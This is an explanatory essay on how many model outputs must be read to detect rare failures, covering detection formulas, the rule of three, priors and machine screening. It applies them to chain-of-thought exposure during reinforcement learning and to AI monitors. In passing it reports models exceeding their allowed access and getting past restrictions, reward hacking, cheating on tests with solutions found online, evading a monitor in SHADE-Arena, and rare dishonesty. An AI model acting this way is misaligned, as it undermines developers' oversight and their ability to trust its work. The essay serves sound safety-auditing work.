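# How many model outputs must be read to detect a rare failure

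## What an inspector can conclude from reading n outputs

Companies that train large language models check their work partly by reading what the models write. During a training run, developers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and can generate outputs from each one. An output is the text a model produces in reply to one prompt, from a one-line answer to an agent's long transcript. An inspector who reads these outputs hopes to catch, among other things, an objective bug, which is an error in the training code or in the reward (the score that determines which outputs training reinforces) that makes the model learn something other than what its developers intended.

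*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favoured the text it should have discouraged. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the change also flipped the sign of a penalty that keeps the model's text close to ordinary language. Together, the two errors produced fluent text that was as bad as possible. A fault like this affects nearly every output, so the first person to open a file of outputs will see it without needing statistics.

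A bug may spoil one output in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and the inspector has to know how many outputs are enough to read. The failure rate, p, is the share of outputs, drawn at random from a stated population, that show the fault. The population has to be stated because a rate of harmful output depends on more than the model, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Different prompts, a different sampling method or a stricter definition of failure will change the rate even when the model stays the same.

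The number n counts outputs rather than prompts because models generate text with some randomness, and the same prompt can pass on one try and fail on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict on a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority verdict over twenty replies to the same prompt only 92.5% of the time.

### The detection formula

Draw one output at random. It shows the fault with probability p and is sound with probability 1 − p. If a second output is independent of the first, the chance that both are sound is (1 − p)², and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)^n. In every other case the reading turns up at least one failure, so

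detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the failure rate p is 1% and the inspector reads fifty outputs, the probability of seeing no failures is (0.99)^50, or about 0.61. The inspector has a 39% chance of seeing the fault, and will more often than not finish believing that there is none.

To choose n in advance, call the wanted detection probability C and set (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − C), and therefore

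n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole output. The table below works this out for four failure rates.

| Failure rate p | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each step down the table, to a rarer fault, multiplies the number of outputs to read by about ten, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence increases it by only about half. Detecting a fault at 0.01% already requires more outputs than one person can read carefully in a reasonable time.

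The same calculation applies outside language models. Veterinary inspectors use it to look for diseased animals in a herd, and an official Slovenian table for them, gov.si's *Statisticna tabela*, gives the same 29, 299 and 2,995 for an unlimited population. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) arrives at 2,995 for software that reads financial documents, with the warning that the figure is an illustration and not a recommended sample size. Kaur applies the calculation to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, has more than the 299 needed to detect a failure rate of 1% but far fewer than the 2,995 needed for 0.1%.

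### The rule of three

Most readings of a reasonably healthy model find no failures. To judge what such a result shows, the inspector can solve the same equation for p, the failure rate that would have left only a 5% chance of finding no failures in n outputs. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

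If none of n outputs shows the fault, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1% after 300 clean outputs and 0.1% after 3,000. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) recommends the approximation for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%. The paper encourages surgeons to use the rule and applies it to published series of keyhole operations that had reported no major blood vessel injury with loss of limb or life. The upper bound ranged from 4 such injuries in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

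Some sources use a constant other than 3. *Detecting a single event*, by Bland, uses the conventional two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% rather than 5% above the upper limit, so its constant is about 3.7. Its table lists 350 clean cases as enough to put the rate below 1%, but this number is rounded, and the exact two-sided figure is 368. The one-sided version is the natural choice for an inspector who only cares whether the rate is too high.

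An inspector checking for several kinds of fault may need a looser bound than the rule of three gives. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies the highest rate among all the categories that did not appear in a sample. With M possible categories and an allowed error of α, a simple and rather cautious upper bound on that rate is ln(M/α)/n. For twenty kinds of fault at 95% confidence, ln(20/0.05) is about 6, so the bound is about 6/n instead of 3/n. If the inspector finds no faults at all, 3/n is still enough, because it bounds the combined rate of all faults and therefore the rate of each kind. The looser bound is needed when some faults did appear and the inspector wants to bound the rates of those that didn't. Colombi and colleagues also prove that if the number of possible faults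 is unlimited, no useful bound fixed in advance holds in every case, so the bound has to depend on the pattern of what the sample contained.

Bounds from separate readings do not combine well either. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that combining several such bounds compounds the rule's conservatism. If 600 clean outputs are split into two halves, each half gives a bound of 1%, and the average is also 1%, although the 600 together give 0.5%.

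### Two statements that sound alike

After 299 clean outputs an inspector may write either of these sentences in a report:

- If the failure rate were 1%, I would probably have seen a failure.
- Having seen no failure, I conclude that the rate is probably below 1%.

The probability that a planned sample will detect a failure is easy to confuse with the confidence we can have once the sample has been read. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US animal health agency APHIS, uses "confidence level" for both: the probability of detection before data are collected, and the "degree of certainty or confidence in detection" afterwards. More than forty years after the rule of three, Hanley (2026) observes in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print* that users still commonly misread confidence intervals despite all the warnings.

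The detection formula is enough to support the claim "I would probably have seen a failure", which is about the reading, but not "The rate is probably below 1%", taken as a probability about the rate. Hanley's online textbook, *Statistical Inference*, explains that standard confidence statements concern the data and the performance of the procedure, and assign no probabilities to the values of the unknown quantity. The 95% guarantee means that, whatever the true rate is, the bound will fall below it in at most 5% of readings.

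The chance that a run has a bug after a reader finds no failures depends on the prior, which is the probability given to the bug before reading anything. Suppose a laboratory does 1,000 training runs, 200 of them have a bug that spoils 1% of outputs, and the other 800 never show the failure. Someone reads 299 outputs from every run. About 10 of the 200 buggy runs show no failures, along with all 800 sound ones, so a run with no observed failures has a 10 in 810, or 1.2%, chance of having the bug. Now suppose that 900 of the 1,000 runs have the bug, perhaps because someone has just rewritten the reward code in a hurry. About 45 buggy runs and all 100 sound ones show no failures, so the chance rises to 31%. The calculation follows a formula in *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) for the confidence that a herd is free of disease.

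The example makes the inspector's task look easier than it can be, because its sound runs never fail. Kaur also treats the case where a healthy model fails occasionally. Cutting the odds of a 1% failure rate by a factor of ten takes 230 clean outputs if the alternative is a rate of zero, and 458 if the alternative is 0.5%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, clean outputs on all 520 AdvBench prompts multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, which is very weak evidence.

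### Where the prior comes from

Analysts often avoid the awkwardness of choosing a prior by using a default one, designed to express ignorance and let the data determine the result. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that this approach fails when the count of events is zero.

This example comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and doctors have given a new one to 167 patients without a reaction. The raw frequency of reactions to the new agent is zero, but the rule of three puts the upper bound on its risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. Neither number helps a doctor much in choosing between the two agents.

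Statisticians can describe the prior with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. This prior carries the same weight as having already seen a events in a + b trials. After n further trials without an event, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n), with mean a/(a + b + n). Because the data contribute no events, the numerator comes entirely from the prior, and statisticians who agree on wanting a neutral prior disagree on a. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) gives a 95% bound of 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), gives about 1.1% for the 167 patients. As a and b shrink towards zero, a limit that some statisticians also defend, the bound approaches zero. All of these symmetrical priors also put half their weight on rates above 50%, although nobody believed beforehand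 that the new agent would injure most of the patients who received it.

Winkler and colleagues prefer to state prior knowledge openly. They centre the prior on the old agent's rate of 0.15% and add a 95% belief that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. Together, these judgements are equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three.

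They also show that a deliberately high estimate of a test's error rate can make a real illness look less likely. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after some 13,000 correct negatives. If the rule of three's bound is used as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder is below 2%, compared with 5.3% using the average rate from a carefully chosen prior.

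Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, still favor a default prior. They find that among the common defaults only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three, and they recommend the uniform one. They have a point, because much of the reassurance in that 0.11% came from the prior, which had almost ruled out rates above 0.75% before the first patient. A record of past training runs is an even weaker guide when the code has just changed. It seems sensible for an inspector to report 3/n as the rate that the reading can exclude, and to use an openly stated prior when someone has to decide whether to stop the run.

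Even if the true failure rate is within the 3/n bound, the next n outputs can contain more than three failures. If the rate is exactly 3/n, they will contain three on average, and more than three about 35% of the time. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, correctly explain the rule as meaning that after n patients without an event, three events among the next n would be quite possible. Tuyl and colleagues reject the further step of treating three as a reasonable upper limit for the next sample, and the 35% figure supports them.

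### Reading until the first failure

An inspector can read until the first failure instead of fixing n in advance. If E is the average number of outputs this takes, then E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the inspector always reads one output and, with probability 1 − p, finds it sound and still has an average of E more to read. Solving gives E = 1/p, which is 100 outputs at a failure rate of 1%.

At a 1% failure rate, finding the first failure takes 100 outputs on average, but single searches vary widely. Half end by the 69th output, more than a third continue past the 100th, and one in twenty continues past the 298th. If an inspector has read 100 outputs without finding a failure and the rate really is 1%, the expected wait is another 100 outputs.

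Stopping at the first failure is a good way to learn that a fault exists but a bad way to measure how common it is, because a failure that happens to come early inflates the estimate. An inspector who finds the first failure on the fifth output and reports a rate of one in five will sometimes be badly wrong. Such estimates are also too high on average, at about 4.7% when the true rate is 1%.

### When the pile is small

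The formula so far assumes an unlimited supply of outputs. If the inspector instead wants to know whether a file of 1,000 saved outputs contains failures, each sound output read leaves fewer unread ones that could be failures. The inspector therefore needs to read somewhat fewer outputs than with an unlimited supply.

The correction is simplest from the failures' side. Suppose that D of the N outputs in the file are faulty and the inspector reads n at random. Any one faulty output escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all D escape with probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Solving for n, with a small adjustment because the D escapes are not quite independent, gives

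n ≈ [1 − (1 − C)^(1/D)] × [N − (D − 1)/2].

LibreTexts' *Sampling to Detect Disease* gives the example of a herd of 1,000 pigs, 10 of them sick. Detecting the disease requires testing 258 animals for 95% confidence and 367 for 99%. Without the correction for finite population size, the figures would be 299 and 459. The difference shrinks quickly as the population grows. In the Slovenian table, detecting a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes a sample of 258 from a population of 1,000 and 294 from a population of 10,000. Sergeant's rule is to use the uncorrected formula whenever the sample is less than a tenth of the population.

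If only one output in a file of 1,000 is faulty, an inspector must read 950 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. The inspector therefore has to read almost the whole file to be confident that it contains no faulty outputs.

For a training run, though, the small-pile correction is often the wrong one to use, because the inspector usually cares about the checkpoint's behavior rather than the file itself. The file is only a sample of the outputs the checkpoint could produce. An inspector who reads all 1,000 outputs and finds no failures knows that the file is clean, but can conclude only that the checkpoint's failure rate is probably under 0.3%, with all the difficulties about "probably" described above.

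### What the formula takes for granted

Every number so far assumes that the outputs are drawn at random from the population the inspector wants to assess. LibreTexts warns that without formal random selection, nobody can quantify the confidence. It gives the example of pigs examined at slaughter. If a disease kills most of the pigs that catch it, few infected pigs reach the slaughterhouse. An inspector has the same problem when reading only the outputs that scored best, or those left after a filter has removed the broken ones.

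The outputs must also be independent and share one failure rate. These conditions do not hold if a bug affects only a few kinds of prompt and the sample takes many outputs from the same few prompts. The reader must recognise every failure, but real readers miss some. The veterinary formulas also assume that the test never raises a false alarm, so an inspector needs to decide what counts as a failure before reading, then check each suspected case.

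Reading outputs individually can only reveal a fault that is visible in a single output. A bug that doubles how often a model uses some phrase may leave every output looking sound, so an inspector could read all 29,956 outputs without finding a problem in any of them.

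## The case that about a hundred outputs are enough

Many bugs are visible in a single output, though some faults are not. Different tasks in a training run often share reward code, so an error in the shared code affects every task that uses it. The reversed reward of 2019, which spoiled nearly every output, is an extreme case. A bug that affects a large share of training also has the most opportunity to change the model, so the most damaging bugs will often be among the easiest to find. An inspector who reads 100 random outputs has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 3% of all outputs.

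At three minutes each, 100 outputs also take only five hours to read, whereas the 2,995 needed for a fault at 0.1% would take about 150. Long agent transcripts take more time, but the ratio stays the same. The benefit of reading more also falls quickly. For a fault at 1%, the first 100 outputs give a 63% chance of detection, the second 100 add 23 percentage points, and the third 100 add only about 8.

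A person who reads without a checklist is looking for every kind of fault at once. If a model has ten unrelated faults, each in 1% of outputs, reading a hundred outputs will reveal about six of them on average, and some may be kinds nobody had thought to test for.

### The error in Claude's reward code

A series of errors at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, provides real failure rates on which to test this argument. In reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses a reward, each attempt at a task is called an episode, and the environment supplies the task and its scoring. Recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic tries to keep this reasoning out of the reward because developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward depended on the reasoning, training could teach the model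 to write reasoning that scores well even if it doesn't reflect what the model is about to do.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected customers, discloses that a technical error passed chains of thought to the reward code in about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes all came from three parts of the training mix: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which are trained to score how good a reply is. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gives no share of episodes for those two.

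Before training, Anthropic had checked its environments for rewards that a model could exploit and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its reward. It made many repairs as a result, but acknowledges that some faulty environments still got through. Anthropic doesn't know how far the exposure changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing it down.

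In the post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argue that auditing 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function "would have likely caught" the accidental training against the chain of thought (CoT). They think noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, although they describe their account of events inside Anthropic as wild speculation.

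The detection formula supports a sample of about a hundred. If 8% of reward inputs contain a chain of thought that should not be there, an inspector who reads 30 inputs has a 91.8% chance of finding at least one case, and reading 36 raises the chance to 95%. An inspector who reads 100 has a 99.98% chance and can expect to find about eight cases.

The 99.98% chance of success applies when the inspector draws reward inputs at random from all the episodes in the run. The post treats 8% as the share of environments with the bug, but Anthropic's figure is a share of episodes. Some environments supply many more episodes than others, so an inspector who picks environments at random from a list will have a different chance of success.

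Redwood Research points out that nobody may have a representative set of environments to sample from until the first production model has been through training. An audit during the training of Opus 4.6 might therefore have come too late for that model, but it could still have protected Mythos Preview.

### Smaller errors of the same kind

An earlier error also affected Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research concedes that an audit would have been less likely to find that one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that it affected less than 0.01% of training episodes, disproportionately in the later parts of training. In all of those episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Even at a rate of 0.01%, reading 100 episodes would give a just under 1% chance of finding the error.

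Two other cases fall in between. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, reports accidental supervision of the chain of thought in roughly 0.1% of episodes. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a similar mistake at OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's graders, which are language models that score episodes, had access to the chain of thought. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its reasoning models.

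The table shows the detection formula applied to all four errors, assuming that reward inputs are sampled at random and that the inspector recognises every exposed chain of thought.

| Model | Share of episodes | Chance with 30 readings | Chance with 100 readings | Readings for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 91.8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 36% | 78% | 199 |
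| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 3% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (earlier error) | under 0.01% | under 0.3% | under 1% | over 29,956 |

A hundred readings would more likely than not have revealed OpenAI's error, but they would probably have missed the one in Opus 4.8.

Most bugs that affect so few episodes probably do little harm, which supports reading a small sample, but these cases give some reason for doubt. Redwood Research considers it plausible that even the smallest error affected behaviour, because so much of it fell near the end of training, and suggests that auditors give extra attention to the most influential parts of a run. In its review of the OpenAI case, Redwood Research also notes that a tiny fraction of a frontier company's reinforcement learning may still exceed the total used in almost any published experiment on how such training damages the chain of thought. It nevertheless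 accepts most of OpenAI's evidence that the damage in this case was small.

The system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, mentions only the error that affected under 0.01% of episodes. Anthropic disclosed the error that affected 8% of episodes in Mythos Preview in April, although it had also been present in the training of Opus 4.6. Anthropic seems to have found a very rare error while missing a much more common one of the same type. Reading 100 outputs could easily have revealed the more common error, so most likely nobody was reading random reward inputs with this problem in mind.

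### Reading answers or reading reward inputs

Redwood Research's claim is about the input to the reward function, so an inspector needs to read the text that the reward code received. An inspector who read 100 of the model's answers instead would probably have found nothing. If the reward code for a spreadsheet task receives the model's reasoning by mistake, the reasoning and the spreadsheet can both look normal. Even a full transcript doesn't help unless it shows which parts went to the reward code.

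Testing the finished model may not reveal the error. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggested other possible causes, including training on reasoning text from earlier models. A comparison by a commenter on Redwood Research's post points the other way. The exposure affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8, yet the two models did about equally well at avoiding detection in the same test. The models in each comparison also differ in other ways, so neither comparison can settle the error's effect. If purpose-built tests leave that effect uncertain, someone reading ordinary answers is unlikely to notice it.

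A hypothetical case in Redwood Research's review illustrates how much the choice of material can matter. Suppose that in 0.1% of the episodes scored by OpenAI's affected grader, the model's reasoning mentions that it wants power, and that the grader gives only those episodes a worse score. They would make up 1.5 in every 100,000 episodes overall. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which appears to be a slip.) An inspector searching for such remarks would have to read about 200,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one, and the search would get harder as training taught the model to leave the remarks out. An inspector who reads grader inputs, and knows that no chain of thought should appear there, would need to read 199 inputs for the same chance of finding the problem.

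Redwood Research makes its claim on the condition that someone has clearly told the auditor that keeping the chain of thought out of the reward was an objective. The case of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, suggests why this condition is needed. Its chains of thought were also exposed during training, which Redwood Research attributes to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid such exposure at all. An auditor at that time could have read a hundred reward inputs, seen reasoning in some of them and assumed that it belonged there.

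Even informed people disagree about when an exposure counts as a failure. One commenter on Redwood Research's post argued that the 8% error had no effect on training, because the reward in office or computer tasks should depend only on whether the model completed the task. Another replied that a scorer model would naturally mark down reasoning that states an intention to cheat. Anthropic's disclosure that preference models received some of the reasoning supports the second view, but it doesn't show how much the scores changed.

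This weakens the argument from open-minded reading. A reader without a checklist can notice a failure that looks wrong, such as gibberish or an answer to a different question, but misplaced reasoning in a reward input looks wrong only to someone who knows the design. And once a company has written the requirement down, it may not need a person to check it. Redwood Research describes an automated test that alters the chain of thought, leaves the rest of the episode alone and checks whether the reward changes. A commenter called the problem solved in software development, where engineers routinely run such tests before they deploy. The commenter has a good point about this bug. Reading a hundred outputs is more useful for faults that no one has yet written a test for, provided the reader knows the system well enough to notice that something is wrong.

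### Thirty traces and a stopping rule

Husain and Shankar (2026) give similar advice to developers of language model applications in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*. They recommend starting with 100 varied traces, each the complete record of one user session, and annotating at least the first 30 by hand. The reader writes free-form notes about anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view, and only then asks an AI agent to search the remaining traces for similar problems. A person accepts or rejects each suggestion. They keep the first pass manual because an agent's early guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that take product knowledge to recognize.

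A reader of 30 random traces has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 9.5% of sessions and a 50% chance of seeing one that affects 2.3%. The chance is 26% for a fault in 1% of sessions and 3% for a fault in 0.1%. Someone who reads all 100 traces has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects about 3% of sessions and a 50% chance of seeing one that affects 0.7%.

These figures count sessions, and a session can contain many replies. If a fault occurs independently in 1% of replies and each session has ten replies, about 9.6% of sessions will contain the fault, so reading 30 sessions is enough to find it with 95% confidence. Those sessions contain 300 replies, the usual number needed to detect a 1% fault. But replies in the same session are probably not independent, because they share a user and a subject.

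Husain and Shankar also ask for traces from different users and workflows. This improves the chance of finding a fault in a rarely used part of the product, but the sample is no longer a random draw from ordinary use, so the percentages above are only a rough guide.

Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 traces and continuing until new ones no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the reader's description of the known ones. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation.

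Saturation can arrive while many kinds of failure are still unseen. In the earlier example of a model with ten unrelated faults at 1% each, about four are still unseen on average after 100 readings. There is nearly an even chance that the next 20 readings will show none of those four, so a reader who stops after 20 outputs with nothing new will often stop too early. Taken alone, those 20 outputs put a 95% upper bound of 14% on the combined rate of all the kinds not yet seen. Even that bound is too low, because the reader kept going until 20 outputs in a row showed nothing new.

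Stopping after about 100 outputs does little harm to a developer deciding what to fix first, since the faults that turn up early tend to be the common ones. But an inspector who needs 95% confidence of catching a fault that occurs in 0.1% of outputs has to read about 3,000, so stopping at 100 would leave about 2,900 unread.

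## The case for machine screening before human reading

Reading a hundred outputs will reliably reveal a fault that occurs in at least 3% of a model's outputs, but some of the behaviour that developers most want to catch is far rarer. A person reading at random would need years to find it. The alternative is to have software read a very large number of outputs and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Developers call this software a monitor, and it is usually a language model itself.

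### Rare behaviour in a real training run

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, during reinforcement learning, the model went beyond the access its task allowed in about 0.2% of episodes. It tried to get past one particular kind of restriction in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes.

The table shows how many randomly chosen transcripts a person must read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The hours are for 10,000-word transcripts read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading.

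| Share of episodes | Readings for 95% | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,040 hours |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 4,160 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 20,800 hours |

One person working 40 hours a week without holidays would need two years for the middle row and ten years for the last. Transcripts full of code and error messages probably take longer to read than prose. Each transcript of this length takes about 42 minutes, so a hundred take 69 hours, compared with five hours for a hundred short outputs.

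Anthropic used software to find these cases in a sample of several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. Tools built on Claude Opus 4.6 summarised each transcript and rated how surprising or concerning the summarised behaviour was. Several researchers then reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. The 0.2% is the share of episodes that the tools flagged, so the true rate may be somewhat higher or lower.

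Experts also read "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts by hand during Anthropic's wider assessment of the model. If they had drawn 1,000 at random from training, they would have had a 9.5% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of episodes.

Some rates from Anthropic's internal use of the model are even lower. Its monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour by earlier versions in less than 0.0002% of completions. Detecting behaviour that rare with 95% confidence would require reading at least 1.5 million randomly chosen completions.

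Rare failures are worth finding, even though the most damaging training bugs tend to be common, because a single bad action can do harm when a model can act on real computer systems. A failure rate of 0.01% produces a hundred cases in every million outputs. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model.

Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before allowing internal use, but missed the most concerning behaviours. Anthropic says this was partly because many of the worst behaviours are rare, so testers need many transcripts to spot them. It also found that its automated tests could not easily imitate very long working sessions, so more transcripts alone might not have solved the problem.

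### How two government institutes read transcripts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a workload of similar size. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. Many were longer than 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000 words, reading them all would take about 4,400 hours. The true figure could be much higher, since AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* compares the length of many of the transcripts to that of an entire novel.

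The team first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noticed that some models refused to do the work and others gave up after a while. They then used simple programs to measure message lengths and search for phrases, and asked a language model to label messages in a subset of transcripts. They found that one model had refused in at least 30% of its attempts, so its low score was a poor measure of its ability.

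People can find a fault that appears in 30% of a model's transcripts without software, and the team had already noticed this one by reading. The software was useful for measuring how widespread it was, but people had to read first to know what to measure.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) looked for models that cheat on tests and concluded that the number of tests and models made it "infeasible to rely on manual review of every transcript". It instead gives each transcript to three reviewer models, along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each reviewer flags any cheating with a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports the cases where their average confidence is at least 5.

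This search found some rare cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges that each model attempted several times, CAISI identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used a solution it had found online and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. CAISI found none for the other models it tested.

OpenAI has applied the same approach on a much larger scale. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's monitor screened tens of millions of records of internal coding work over five months. It raised moderate-severity alerts for about 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in ten thousand, and OpenAI's safety and security staff reviewed them. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests.

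### How much reading a monitor saves

The saving depends on the monitor's recall, r, which is the share of failures it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, which is the share of sound outputs it flags.

Take a million outputs with a failure rate p of 0.01%, a monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. There are 100 real failures, of which the monitor flags 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 sound outputs. The flagged pile therefore has about 1,090 outputs, and 90 of them, or 8.3%, are real failures. In general,

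share of flagged outputs that are real = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f].

After screening, the inspector can use the same detection formula with a failure rate of 8.3% instead of 0.01%. Reading 35 flagged outputs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one real failure, provided the inspector recognises it. If each output is 10,000 words long, this takes about 24 hours, compared with 20,800 hours without screening.

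The monitor has to read about 32,000 outputs to flag 35. Because it misses a tenth of the failures, this is slightly more than the 29,956 a person would have had to read without it, but the monitor now does nearly all the reading.

The next table varies the quality of the monitor and keeps the failure rate at 0.01%.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Real share of flagged outputs | Flagged outputs to read for 95% | Outputs the monitor reads |
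|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 8.3% | 35 | 32,100 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 335 | 33,200 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 62 | 59,100 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 302 | 299,000 |

If false alarms rise tenfold, the inspector has to read about ten times as many outputs, but 335 is still manageable. Starting with a monitor that flags too much is therefore sensible. CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers, then manually review the flagged cases and refine the instructions to reduce false positives.

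False alarms are a much bigger problem when nobody reads the flagged outputs. In the example, the monitor flags 0.109% of outputs although only 0.01% are faulty, so reporting the flagged share as the failure rate would overstate it about elevenfold. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to score coding transcripts for misbehaviour and took particular care to avoid false alarms. That is the right priority for estimating a rate, but an inspector who will read every flagged output can tolerate many more false alarms.

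### Failures the monitor was not built to notice

A monitor can have high recall for one kind of failure and almost none for another. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI and several other organisations, describes a search for refusals that used the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but a manual review showed that models also refuse in many other ways, some without any obvious keyword. A language model is a better monitor than a list of three words, but it still depends on instructions from people who have some idea of what to look for.

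Anthropic tested the recall of its training monitor on a varied set of realistic reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them as severe issues had they emerged in training. It also reliably detected all the datasets in a second group, which earlier research had shown can cause a model to misbehave more widely than the data would suggest.

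The hacks that the monitor missed included some in which the model completed only the graded part of a task and one in which it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. The monitor detected the tool misuse in another attempted hack but classified it as inefficient work.

Anthropic's 90% figure applies to the hacks in its test, so it differs from the 90% recall in the worked example. If a monitor misses one in ten cases of the same fault at random, having it read about 11% more outputs compensates, but extra reading doesn't help if the monitor misses one kind of fault every time. Anthropic also already knew about the hacks it tested, and recall for unfamiliar ones is probably lower.

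Suppose a monitor cannot detect a new fault, so it flags faulty outputs at the same 0.1% rate as sound ones. The fault is then as common among flagged outputs as among all outputs. If it occurs in 0.01% of outputs, an inspector would have to read 29,956 flagged outputs, and the monitor would have to screen about 30 million to supply them. Without the monitor, the inspector would also have to read 29,956 outputs, chosen at random.

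Developers try to help the monitor catch failures its instructions don't describe by also giving it an open-ended instruction. Anthropic's tool looked for anything surprising or concerning, and CAISI's reviewers could put a case in a category called "other". This probably helps, although it is hard to say how much. Developers could test it by leaving a known kind of failure out of the instructions and measuring how often the monitor still flags it.

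Even a good monitor can miss a fault if it reads the wrong material. The reward code for Mythos Preview received chains of thought by mistake, but a monitor checking transcripts for strange behaviour would have had nothing to flag, because the model could still behave normally.

### Reading the unflagged pile

The inspector can check for missed failures by reading a random sample of the outputs that the monitor didn't flag. Dubois and colleagues recommend this when a monitor reports only positive detections. If all m sampled outputs are sound, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/m on the failure rate among unflagged outputs.

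Sampling the unflagged outputs to look for missed failures brings back the problem the monitor was supposed to solve. In the worked example, 99.9% of outputs are unflagged, so sampling from them is almost the same as sampling from everything. Bounding the rate of missed failures at 0.01% again requires reading about 30,000 outputs and finding no failures.

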